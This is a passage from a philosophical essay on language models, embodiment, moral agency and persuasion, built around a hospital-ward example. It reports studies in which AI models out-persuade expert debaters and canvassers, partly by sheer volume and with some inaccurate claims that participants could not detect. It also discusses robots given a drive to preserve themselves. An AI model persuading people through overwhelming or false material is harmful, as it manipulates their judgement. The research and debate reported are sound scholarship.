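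## Whether language alone gives a machine a place in the human world

A language model given the ward's records would know the ward only through words. Graff argued that trained networks lack the form of life that leads people to go on from examples in the same way. That argument leaves open whether talk could supply one. Hubert Dreyfus thought it could not, because people understand things by using their bodies to deal with them. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who studies how scientists learn from one another, also doubted that computers could be intelligent, but he thought Dreyfus was wrong about the reason.

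*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes a disagreement between Dreyfus and Collins about how people become experts. Dreyfus holds that individuals are essentially embodied and become experts through practice. Collins holds that they are essentially social and become experts through socialisation, which means growing into the ways of a group by living and talking with its members. If Collins is right, enough conversation of the right kind might give a language model what it lacks, whereas no amount would if Dreyfus is right.

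### Chairs, lions and Madeleine

Dreyfus doubted that anything without a body and a life like ours could know what a chair is, because chairs suit creatures whose knees bend as ours do and who write and give lectures. Collins replied in 1996 using Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. In a passage reprinted in Collins and Evans's *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), he argues that we would fail to understand the lion because nearly all its friends have lions' bodies and lions' interests, not because of its own body. He thinks a cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as we do, "in spite of its funny legs".

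Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, therefore separates the community from the individual. He accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, so a community of creatures that never sat down would have no word for a chair. But he thinks one member can learn the language without having the body. The palliative nurse has never been close to death herself, but she learned much of what she knows about it from patients who were.

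In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, who had been blind and almost totally disabled from birth but spoke with complete fluency. She seemed to be a real case of someone learning a language without a typical human body, and the AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus for that reason. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine, but still held that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them.

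Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this was crucial. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who took his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later worked with Dreyfus for a year, developed the reply with Lima. They pointed out that other people fed, washed and carried Madeleine, that she could feel loved or hated, and that she could ask for water when she was thirsty. She was also a daughter and a friend. Collins and Evans accept all this for the sake of argument, but ask where her understanding of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation.

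That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Madeleine could understand only what she had experienced, but it also makes her much less useful as evidence about machines. She was thirsty before she had a word for water, and the people who taught her the word also brought her water. A language model learned the word without being thirsty or being brought water. Her case is also weak evidence because Sacks was writing about how she came to use her hands at sixty, not about how she had learned to speak. Collins and Evans call his account an unreliable source for their purpose.

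### Interactional expertise

Collins himself was a better example. From the mid-1990s he spent so much time among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves that he ended up arguing physics with them, though he was not a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to justify building machines four kilometres long.

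Collins called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, acquired by talking with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. A chaplain who had talked with the ward's nurses every day for ten years might have it in nursing, even if she had never set up a morphine pump. Collins and Evans also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, a conjecture that, in principle, someone with only this expertise can become so fluent that no test involving language alone would distinguish them from a practitioner. By "understanding" they mean what shows in conversation, since nobody learns to do the work just by talking about it. They also suspect that this fluency is parasitic on continued contact with practitioners, so the chaplain's would probably decay if she stopped meeting nurses.

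Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *Experiments with interactional expertise* using the imitation game, the forerunner of Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which one belongs to the judge's own group and is answering naturally, and which one is pretending to belong. In some games colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and in others people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind. The experimenters ran similar games with people with and without perfect pitch, the ability to recognise a note without hearing another for comparison.

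The theory predicts the results from who has lived among whom. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk of red jumpers and green lights, so they should pass easily as colour perceivers. Most people without perfect pitch have heard little talk among those who have it, so they should find it hard to pass. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's account, in which judges could not distinguish the colour-blind people from colour perceivers. *Experiments with interactional expertise* concludes more generally that people well socialised in a group's language perform like full members in such conversations, whereas judges can pick out those who are not. The researchers began testing blind people in 2007, expecting to find where the strong hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they did not.

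Ribeiro and Lima object that the game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that colour perceivers wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can try to catch pretenders by asking about traffic lights. A judge who has always seen colours may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge affects the result, but reply that the pretender still has to give plausible answers. Their reply is fair, though passing is less impressive when the judge doesn't know what to ask.

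A reviewer in American Scientist complains that the experiments treat normal colour vision as a kind of expertise. This makes them a doubtful guide to skills such as nursing, but more relevant to Dreyfus's question, because colour-blind people lack the bodily capacity itself, not just practice in using it. The experiments show that a person can talk about an experience she has never had like someone who has had it. They do not test a learner that has had no experiences at all, since every pretender had a body and a childhood.

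### Reading about a community and growing up in one

Collins requires more than fluent talk for membership in human society; otherwise he might already have to accept language models as members. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) count the success of neural networks as partly a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because these systems come much closer than earlier ones to embedding themselves in human societies. But Collins and Thorne think the embedding is incomplete. They say language models are at worst "astonishingly convincing zombies", and decline to say whether the models might have human-like understanding.

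In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that language models miss what children learn in a family, where they first learn to speak and to tell right from wrong. School then adds written language, and a trade or profession adds specialist vocabulary and skills. A language model starts partway through the school stage, with text. Collins speculates that children get their first idea of truth from parents who call the same rattle a rattle every time, whereas the internet offers every possible opinion. He imagines a newborn who can already read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks that she, like a language model, would not form a stable world, even though she would be conscious.

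The argument works better for contested matters than for rattles. Nearly everyone who writes about rattles calls them rattles, so a model trained on that writing does too. Where people disagree, a family or profession tells its newcomers whom to trust, but a collection of text gives a model no such guidance.

Developers try to make up for this afterwards by having people compare a model's answers and using those preferences to adjust its weights. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers acting as surrogate parents. It narrows the gap, because the model no longer depends only on what people happened to write. But a new nurse on a ward is corrected by colleagues she will work with again. If one of them tells her not to mention the son in front of the aunt, she can ask why, or argue that the aunt ought to know, and if she argues well, the staff may change their habit.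 A rater who prefers one answer to another will probably never deal with the model again, and the model has no chance to change the rater's mind about what makes an answer good.

Saved notes, which ChatGPT lacked when Collins was writing, help with part of this. A correction on Monday can now affect what the system writes on Thursday, so it matters who may correct it. Collins and Thorne point out that scientists control who takes part in the conversations that form new knowledge. They think a model that learned continually from everybody's speech would be dangerous because nothing would limit who taught it. Collins had already concluded that a better socialisation is a narrower one. On this view, an assistant that only one ward's staff could correct would be closer to membership than one that learned from millions of strangers.

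Collins does not think the obstacle is permanent. He suggests that a machine would have to be "brought up" in an ordinary family, as researchers once tried with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, and he thinks computers are more promising candidates. Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk. The model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins also lacks one after 45 years among these physicists, which suggests that membership in a community is a matter of degree.

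### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne give an example of knowledge that spread through conversation before it appeared in print. One type of laser worked only if one wire was short, which the circuit diagrams did not make clear. Builders who had spent time with a successful team copied its layout, with a heavy capacitor mounted upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. Others naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. A written explanation came only later, so a model that learned from documents would have acquired this knowledge late.

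Collins and Thorne argue that models often seem to get cleverer because people have written more down. They tested this with a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show has a car in one box and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to B doubles the chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

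In April 2025, all 20 models on the panel advised the contestant to change boxes. Collins and Thorne also received replies from 14 people. They rejected two replies that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

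The contrast is striking, but the test was small. The human participants had just received an explanation of the standard problem, which may have encouraged them to look for a twist, and the models are now well over a year old. The theory is also hard to refute, because Collins and Thorne expect later models to notice the goat's value and would credit this to human discussion of the puzzle or to developers inserting the answer by hand.

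One of the paper's own examples is a problem for its argument. ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors in 2023 but later got it right, presumably because people had discussed it online. Collins then made the doors opaque again but had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, and how it did so "remains a puzzle", according to the paper. Being able to apply a lesson to a new case like this is a good part of what people usually mean by understanding it.

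In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026) sort the failures of language models into 13 kinds and trace them mainly to where the models get their information. If they are right, better access to people's conversations should remove many of the failures.

### The phenomenologists' case

Phenomenologists, philosophers who study how things appear in experience, would say that Collins was too quick to dismiss the body's role. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026), in *Algorithms, Language, and Poetry*, draw on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that thought takes shape in speech, with its tone, rhythm and gesture, and that words are not labels put on finished thoughts. Some speech only repeats settled usage, but speakers can also express something for the first time and so change the language a little.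 When the nurse remarks that the son has not sent the letter back, she may discover what she thinks about him only as she says it.

Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés conclude that computed language, whether rule-based or statistical, derives from embodied expression and cannot exhaust it. They argue for the derivation, which is plainly true of models trained on human writing. But it doesn't follow that computed language cannot exhaust embodied expression. A child's language derives from her parents' language too, and she may go on to say things they never could. To show that a machine could not do the same, they would need an argument about computation, but they mostly offer an account of human speech. They describe their work as conceptual and don't study particular systems. They also distinguish a robot's body, which engineers build for a purpose, from a human body, which is vulnerable and mortal.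 That contrast depends more on what a machine could lose than on what it could learn from talk.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, looks at the mathematics inside a language model. For each word, a mechanism called attention gives every word in the text a relevance score s, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "letter" gets more weight, "crossword" gets less. Shakeri grants that this picks out relevant words without the endless rules that Dreyfus complained about in early AI, but he objects that the model calculates relevance without caring about anything. It might give one reading of the father's silence a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, but he says it could not recognise that some situations require commitment rather than probability.

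Attention puts all words on one scale as a matter of mathematics, but that doesn't mean the whole system must treat honesty and kindness as amounts of the same thing, any more than the nurse must because her neurons all use electrical signals. Shakeri assumes that the machine is "fundamentally world-less". He says so in one sentence, borrowing the word from the lectures in which Heidegger applied it to stones, and he calls his whole reading an interpretive exercise. His essay shows what a Heideggerian would notice about a language model, but it gives no independent reason to think that the model has no world.

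Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, rejects the demand that a text have a living speaker behind it. In his view, the idea that writing matters only as a sign of what someone meant to say is an inherited assumption, which philosophers call logocentrism. He argues that readers have always made the meaning of a text, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a fair reply to people who call a model's output meaningless, but it does not settle whether the model belongs to a community. Nurses, for example, can find plenty of meaning in a text whose writer has no place among them.

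### What would count as membership

An imitation game on the ward could test Collins's view. With everyone's consent, one copy of a model would follow the staff's conversations for six months, and the staff could correct it. A second copy would get only the written records. The ward's nurses would then act as judges, questioning both copies, the chaplain and a practising nurse about things that come up only in talk, such as why nobody breaks bad news in the room by the lift. If the judges could pick out the copy that had only read the records, but not the one that had followed the conversations, that would be good evidence that conversation had made the difference.

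If the chaplain passed and both copies failed, the result would be harder to interpret. Collins could explain the failure by the copies' lack of a childhood, and Dreyfus by their lack of a body. The copies' mistakes might help decide between these explanations. Mistakes about tiredness, lifting and pain would favour Dreyfus's, while mistakes about whom to trust and what counts as a joke would favour Collins's.

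Passing would show that the model could talk like a member, but whether it was one would also depend on how the nurses treated it. If it sent a tactless message, they might think it should have known better, rather than report a fault to the computer department. They might also sometimes let it correct them. But people can treat a machine this way because it has a warm voice, so the nurses' attitude would count only alongside good results in the game. It would count against membership if any visitor could persuade the assistant to abandon what the staff had taught it, or if the hospital could replace it with another company's product without anyone on the ward having to explain anything to the new one.

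## Whether a moral agent needs a body, needs and something to lose

If the hospital replaced its ward assistant with another company's product, the assistant would not be harmed. A nurse who lost her job over a cruel remark to a patient would lose her income, her colleagues and part of her sense of who she is. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than anything a machine could learn, because things matter only to a being with something at stake.

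### Giving a damn

Heidegger's word for having something at stake is care (*Sorge*). In *Being and Time*, he says that a human being's own being is an issue for it. A hospital bed just has its features, but a nurse has to live as some kind of nurse, daughter and friend, and she can do so badly. Death is part of this, because her time is limited and nobody else can live her life for her. Care in this sense is different from kindness, since a callous colleague who thinks only of promotion also has it.

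In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is an Aesop fable in which a farmer's son treads on a snake and dies of its bite, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later tries to make peace, the snake refuses because neither of them will forget their loss. Haugeland thought that a reader who cared about nothing would miss the point.

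Language models can now explain why the farmer's offer fails, so the complaint no longer works as a prediction about what computers can say. It still works as a complaint about what is at stake for them. A model that misread the fable would be no worse off, whereas the nurse would suffer if she misread the dying man. But this version needs a further reason to think that a moral agent must have something at stake. Writers who offer one often combine four requirements:

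- **A body.** A welding robot has one, though it feels nothing.
- **Feeling**, or the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. A newborn baby has this, but nobody holds him responsible for anything.
- **Vulnerability**, which means having needs that can go unmet. A tree can die of drought, although it probably feels nothing.
- **Answerability to others.** A company can be answerable in court without having feelings of its own.

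### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He begins with an invented case. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows that advice and sleeps easily.

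Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, though nobody would call a man shallow for using an app to work out his mortgage payments or for trusting a good mechanic about his engine. Sparrow explains that anyone could do the mortgage calculation for him, but the decision about Zack is Adam's. If it turns out badly, Adam will feel remorse for what he did, and it will not comfort him that the app was the best available.

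That seems right, but it applies to human advisers too. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise uncle, done as he was told and gone to bed. So the case shows that Adam shouldn't hand over his decision, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the app.

Sparrow objects that the app itself lacks moral authority. People's words about a moral question carry weight because of the lives they have led, so one person may have something to say where another, using the same words, does not. Listeners judge this partly from the speaker's face, voice and bearing. A sentiment that is banal when printed on a tea towel can be profound when said by someone who has lived by it. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks it can advise us only as a book can.

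Suppose a colleague whose own father died before she could speak to him tells the nurse, "Don't leave it until Thursday." A student on his first day might say the same thing, or the ward's assistant might. Whether the nurse should tell the man tonight does not depend on which of them says it. Sparrow can hardly disagree, because he thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers and that nobody makes a decision correct just by approving of it.

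Who gives the advice does affect how much reason the nurse has to accept it before she sees the point for herself. She also learns something from the colleague about what it is like to have waited too long. But if the assistant points out that the man may have stopped asking because he is afraid, she can go and look at him with that in mind, and it then matters much less who suggested it. Gaita adds that sentimental or shallow thinking is itself a way of being wrong about ethics and not just a cause of mistakes. This is a fair criticism of a nurse who reaches the right decision out of sentimentality, but her sentimentality doesn't make the decision wrong.

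Sparrow also argues that machines could not act ethically themselves, because their decisions would not be decisions *for* them. For that, we would have to be able to make sense of guilt ruining a machine's life, or of forgiveness transforming it. He thinks the machine would therefore need a body and face expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from pretence. But people with facial paralysis feel remorse too, and others recognise it from what they say and do.

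He also says that no amount of output could remove our doubt about a machine's inner states, and concludes that words such as "remorse" don't apply to it. But being unable to check whether a machine feels remorse doesn't show that it feels none. Tollon's argument about other minds also moved too quickly from what we can check to what is there, although Tollon was arguing for machine agency.

Sparrow's requirement is very demanding, but he doesn't show that machines can never meet it. He allows that a machine might do so through its expressions and its place alongside people in daily life, though he suspects we would then doubt that it was a machine. Engineers can already build faces, and any machine acquires a history if people keep it long enough, but it is harder to make a machine to which that history means something.

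### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can mean anything to a machine that doesn't feel. A moral zombie would behave exactly as a moral agent does but have no experiences. Véliz thinks there could be such a creature, but that it could not be a moral agent. She regards algorithms as partial versions of it. In Moor's terms, she denies that there could be an explicit ethical agent that was not also a full one. Her argument has three steps:

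1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks people must know what some pain is like, but need not have felt every kind. She accepts, for example, that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. For a machine that feels nothing, she says, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

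She also suspects that feeling requires a body like ours, because a faster heartbeat is part of being excited. On this view, a body is needed because it makes feeling possible, so giving a machine arms and legs would not be enough.

Some of her evidence is now out of date. She wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Users now give language models reasons all the time, and the models often change their answers. This doesn't show that reasons matter to the models, but it makes their behaviour weaker evidence that reasons don't matter to them.

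In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies directly to Véliz. She imagines building a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness, and asks what it would lack. It could have desires, since on the most popular account a desire is whatever works with beliefs to produce action. For example, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything about it. The robot could also know that people in pain want the pain to stop, treat this as a reason to help, and change its plan when the facts changed.

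Semler then questions how much our own experience helps us understand that of others. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we have no idea what it feels. These are good examples, but everyone in them has felt something. Véliz thinks some experience is necessary, and Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without any experience.

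Semler makes it plausible that a machine without feelings could pick out the right reasons and act on them. Whether anything would matter to it depends on Véliz's third step. A zombie can want the father to be at peace if a desire is whatever produces the right behaviour, but not if wanting also requires feeling. We couldn't settle this by testing conduct, since the father would be treated the same either way. But he might reasonably prefer a nurse who cared what happened to him, even if a moral agent doesn't have to care.

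Véliz says her more important worry is practical. If people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that make them may escape blame. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it is not evidence about whether their algorithms are moral agents. A hospital can be liable for its nurses' mistakes even though the nurses are moral agents.

Mendieta and Wagner, a philosopher and an engineer, also think feeling is basic to morality, but they are more hopeful about robots. They argue that morality involves emotion before reason, and that a moral being's feelings are tied to a narrative. Narratives also build a sense of being an "I", the author of one's own moral life. The nurse might remember a family she once told too late. That story is part of who she thinks she is, and it makes her uneasy when she is tempted to put off another difficult conversation. Mendieta and Wagner think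 a robot might be socialised into morality this way too.

A robot could record its mistakes and put them into a story about itself, but producing a story is not enough, since a language model can write a convincing memoir of a nurse who never existed. The robot's story would have to affect how it behaved next. If emotion comes first, the story would also have to be about emotions the robot had, so the proposal depends on some way of giving a robot emotions.

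### Machines that can fail to keep going

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have the goal of staying alive, and they pursue it through homeostasis, the process of keeping bodily conditions such as temperature within limits compatible with life. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the way a creature with a mind registers how well this process is going.

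Man and Damasio therefore propose building robots from soft materials, which can sense more of what happens to them. Researchers had already described a soft electronic skin that could detect where it was damaged. The robot would monitor its own condition and act to keep it within safe limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that the robot could not perceive threats to itself without some grasp of its internal state. Man and Damasio think such a machine might come to care about what it does and acquire something like feeling.

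Man has since tested part of the idea in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. They defined the reward by the agent's own needs:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

D, the drive, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal level, and β is a constant that sets the scale. In one simulation the ideal energy level is 0, D is the square of the distance from it, and β is 100. If an agent at −0.4 eats a meal worth 0.1, D falls from 0.16 to 0.09 and the reward is 7, ignoring the small amount of energy the agent uses at each step. The same meal gives an agent at −0.1 a reward of only 1. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier agent, even though nobody assigned a reward to the food itself.

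The researchers wanted to know whether such agents would help one another. Their simplest simulation was based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat or pass food to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at every step high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

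A Possessor that learned only from its own needs hardly ever passed food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy. The agents shared only when the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, so that the Partner's hunger raised the Possessor's drive too. With this coupling, the Possessor passed food often, and when it could also observe the Partner's energy, it learned to pass food when the Partner needed it.

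So neither having needs nor knowing about someone else's needs made an agent kind. This supports Véliz and Semler to different extents. As Véliz says, information about suffering is not enough to move an agent to help. But the missing motive was a term in an equation, which is the kind of desire without feeling that Semler describes.

The agents could also learn to infer each other's needs from outward expressions. Each learned how its own expressions reflected its internal state and then applied this to its partner. The method assumes that both agents express their states in the same way, so a robot that had learned how it expresses its own low battery could not use that knowledge to understand what the dying man means by "I'm all right".

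In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) hope that care for others can develop without anyone building it in. They take two design conditions from Heidegger. Being-in-the-world means the agent's sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the environment, which can therefore change or damage them. Being-towards-death means the agent can enter states from which it cannot recover, with no reset from outside. Such an agent benefits from keeping many possible futures open. Other agents can help with this, so it has a reason to protect them, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

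This is a proposal for experiments, and Yoshida and Man's results count somewhat against it. In their third simulation, either agent could be injured and would then need the other to feed it, but one still helped the other only when the researchers coupled the two agents' needs. Agents with longer lives and more to gain from each other might behave differently. But the nurse's care for a man with a week to live doesn't depend on what he can do for her, and it is hard to see what would make such an agent care for him, since he can do almost nothing for its future.

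*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes internal "viability variables", such as energy and heat, and suggests that success at a task should not make up for a serious failure in them. A robot built this way would not overheat itself to finish a job. That is sensible engineering, but people sometimes have to accept serious harm to themselves to do what is right. A machine that could never do so would have something to lose but could not risk it for anyone.

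A need can be real even if someone designed it, just as the nurse's hunger is her own even though evolution gave it to her. It is more useful to ask whether the need would remain if the agent stopped registering it. A drug that took away the nurse's appetite would not stop her needing food. But if Yoshida and Man fixed their agent's energy at the ideal level, it would no longer need anything, because its need consisted entirely of that number. A physical robot is more like the nurse, because its skin would still tear whatever its software recorded.

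A car without oil also gets damaged, though, and this doesn't matter to the car. A robot that repaired and recharged itself would be closer to a plant, since it would act to keep itself going and things could go badly for it. Whether it minded would still depend on whether it could feel, and Man and Damasio say only that feeling might follow. The robot would have less to lose if engineers could copy everything it had learned into a new body.

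Engineers can therefore make a machine vulnerable, but the stakes this creates are narrow. When the nurse hesitates outside the man's door, she fears hurting him and becoming the kind of nurse who puts things off, rather than fearing for her own survival. These concerns are part of care in Heidegger's sense, and nobody has shown how they could arise from a need for electricity.

### Answering for what one did

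The nurse also has to answer for what she does. In *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) asks whether a machine could do the same. He treats control and knowledge, the two parts of Aristotle's account of voluntary action, as separate conditions for responsibility.

Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could meet the control condition. Sison and Redín object that people fix a machine's goal, but Yang replies that for Aristotle humans don't choose their final end either, since they all want to live well and deliberate about how to do so. He imagines a machine whose operators tell it to cut carbon emissions now. It might judge that investing in clean-energy research would do more good and propose that instead. If the operators overruled it after hearing its reasons, it would be acting under compulsion, as people sometimes do.

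Yang thinks machines would fail the knowledge condition, which requires an agent to know the particulars of her act, such as whom it affects and what will result. He counts the moral significance of the result among these particulars, and says that people perceive it partly through fear, pity and shame. A firefighting robot might assign a high value to saving lives, but it would not understand what it is like to have a family waiting at home.

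Aristotle's text is an awkward basis for this conclusion. The particulars he lists are mostly ordinary facts, which a machine could know. In the same chapter, he says that ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse, because it makes people wicked. By that standard, a machine that knew what it was doing and felt no pity would look more like a bad agent than like something that could not be responsible. To exclude such a machine from moral agency, Yang needs Véliz's claim that a being without feeling cannot act for moral reasons.

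Yang's argument about blame is stronger. Punishment works partly because the wrongdoer loses something, and victims want the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong. Resetting a machine doesn't make it lose anything or acknowledge what it did, and Yang compares it to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill and injured someone. Companies can pay fines, but he points out that people ultimately bear the cost.

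Yang also gives a numerical reason not to let machines decide alone. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 77 per cent chance of getting five judgements in a row right, and less than 60 per cent for ten. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects an early mistake, and the argument would apply equally to a nurse with the same accuracy.

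Being answerable involves giving an account of what one did and bearing the consequences. Engineers and hospitals could arrange for a machine to do much of the first. A machine with a reliable record of its actions could explain them, accept correction and treat the next family differently, and the hospital could require this of it as it does of nurses. To bear consequences, the machine must have something to lose, and if blame is supposed to hurt, it must also be able to feel.

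Of the four requirements, feeling is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows how to build it deliberately or check whether a machine has it. Yang says machines will lack it until researchers solve the "hard problem" of why there is conscious experience at all. But parents have conscious children without solving that problem, so engineers might also produce feeling without understanding how. It would be troubling if they did so on purpose to give people a machine to blame, because they would be creating something that could suffer in order to spare the people who ought to answer for what the machine does. It would also be unnecessary, since the hospital could answer for its assistant itself.

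## Whether a machine that changes minds is a rhetorical agent

A hospital that is responsible for its assistant is also responsible for what the assistant talks people into. Language models can now persuade people of many things, which is relevant to the claim that only someone who has lived among people like the audience can reliably predict what will move them. Researchers can test the claim by comparing how well models and people persuade the same audience.

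### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four such experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The stranger was either a person or one of six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader shifted participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

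| Persuaders | Number | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was not statistically significant. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending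 on the group.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

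Earlier comparisons were less favourable to machines. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. But the studies' results varied widely, none tested a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation.

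One of the seven studies has since been corrected. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents demographic information about the participant. When the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. They also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. Their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and this difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07).

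### Persuasion by volume

The nurse chooses her words for one particular man. If persuasion works that way, a model should do much better when it knows its listener. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that it did only slightly better. When 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models, personalisation added less than one point to the models' effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and that appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones.

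Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared ways of instructing the models. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experiences and exchanging stories) both did worse than the simple instruction, although these two methods seem to depend most on understanding the listener.

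The 2026 experiments suggest the same thing. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

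A defender of the world argument could reply that the machines won by sheer quantity and not by understanding anyone. Quantity may explain their lead, but not why the slowed-down models did as well as debaters who had researched, practised and had coaching. So a persuader can be effective without having lived in the audience's world, at least when writing to strangers about policy and charity. But the models learned from the writing of people who had lived in it, and the experiments don't show that they could have managed without that. The experiments also don't show that a model would out-persuade the nurse. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

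The extra claims were not always true. In the 2025 experiments, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. But participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with attitude change about as strongly as accurate ones.

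The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. If so, some participants gave in to the amount of material rather than to the reasons in it.

### Success and skill

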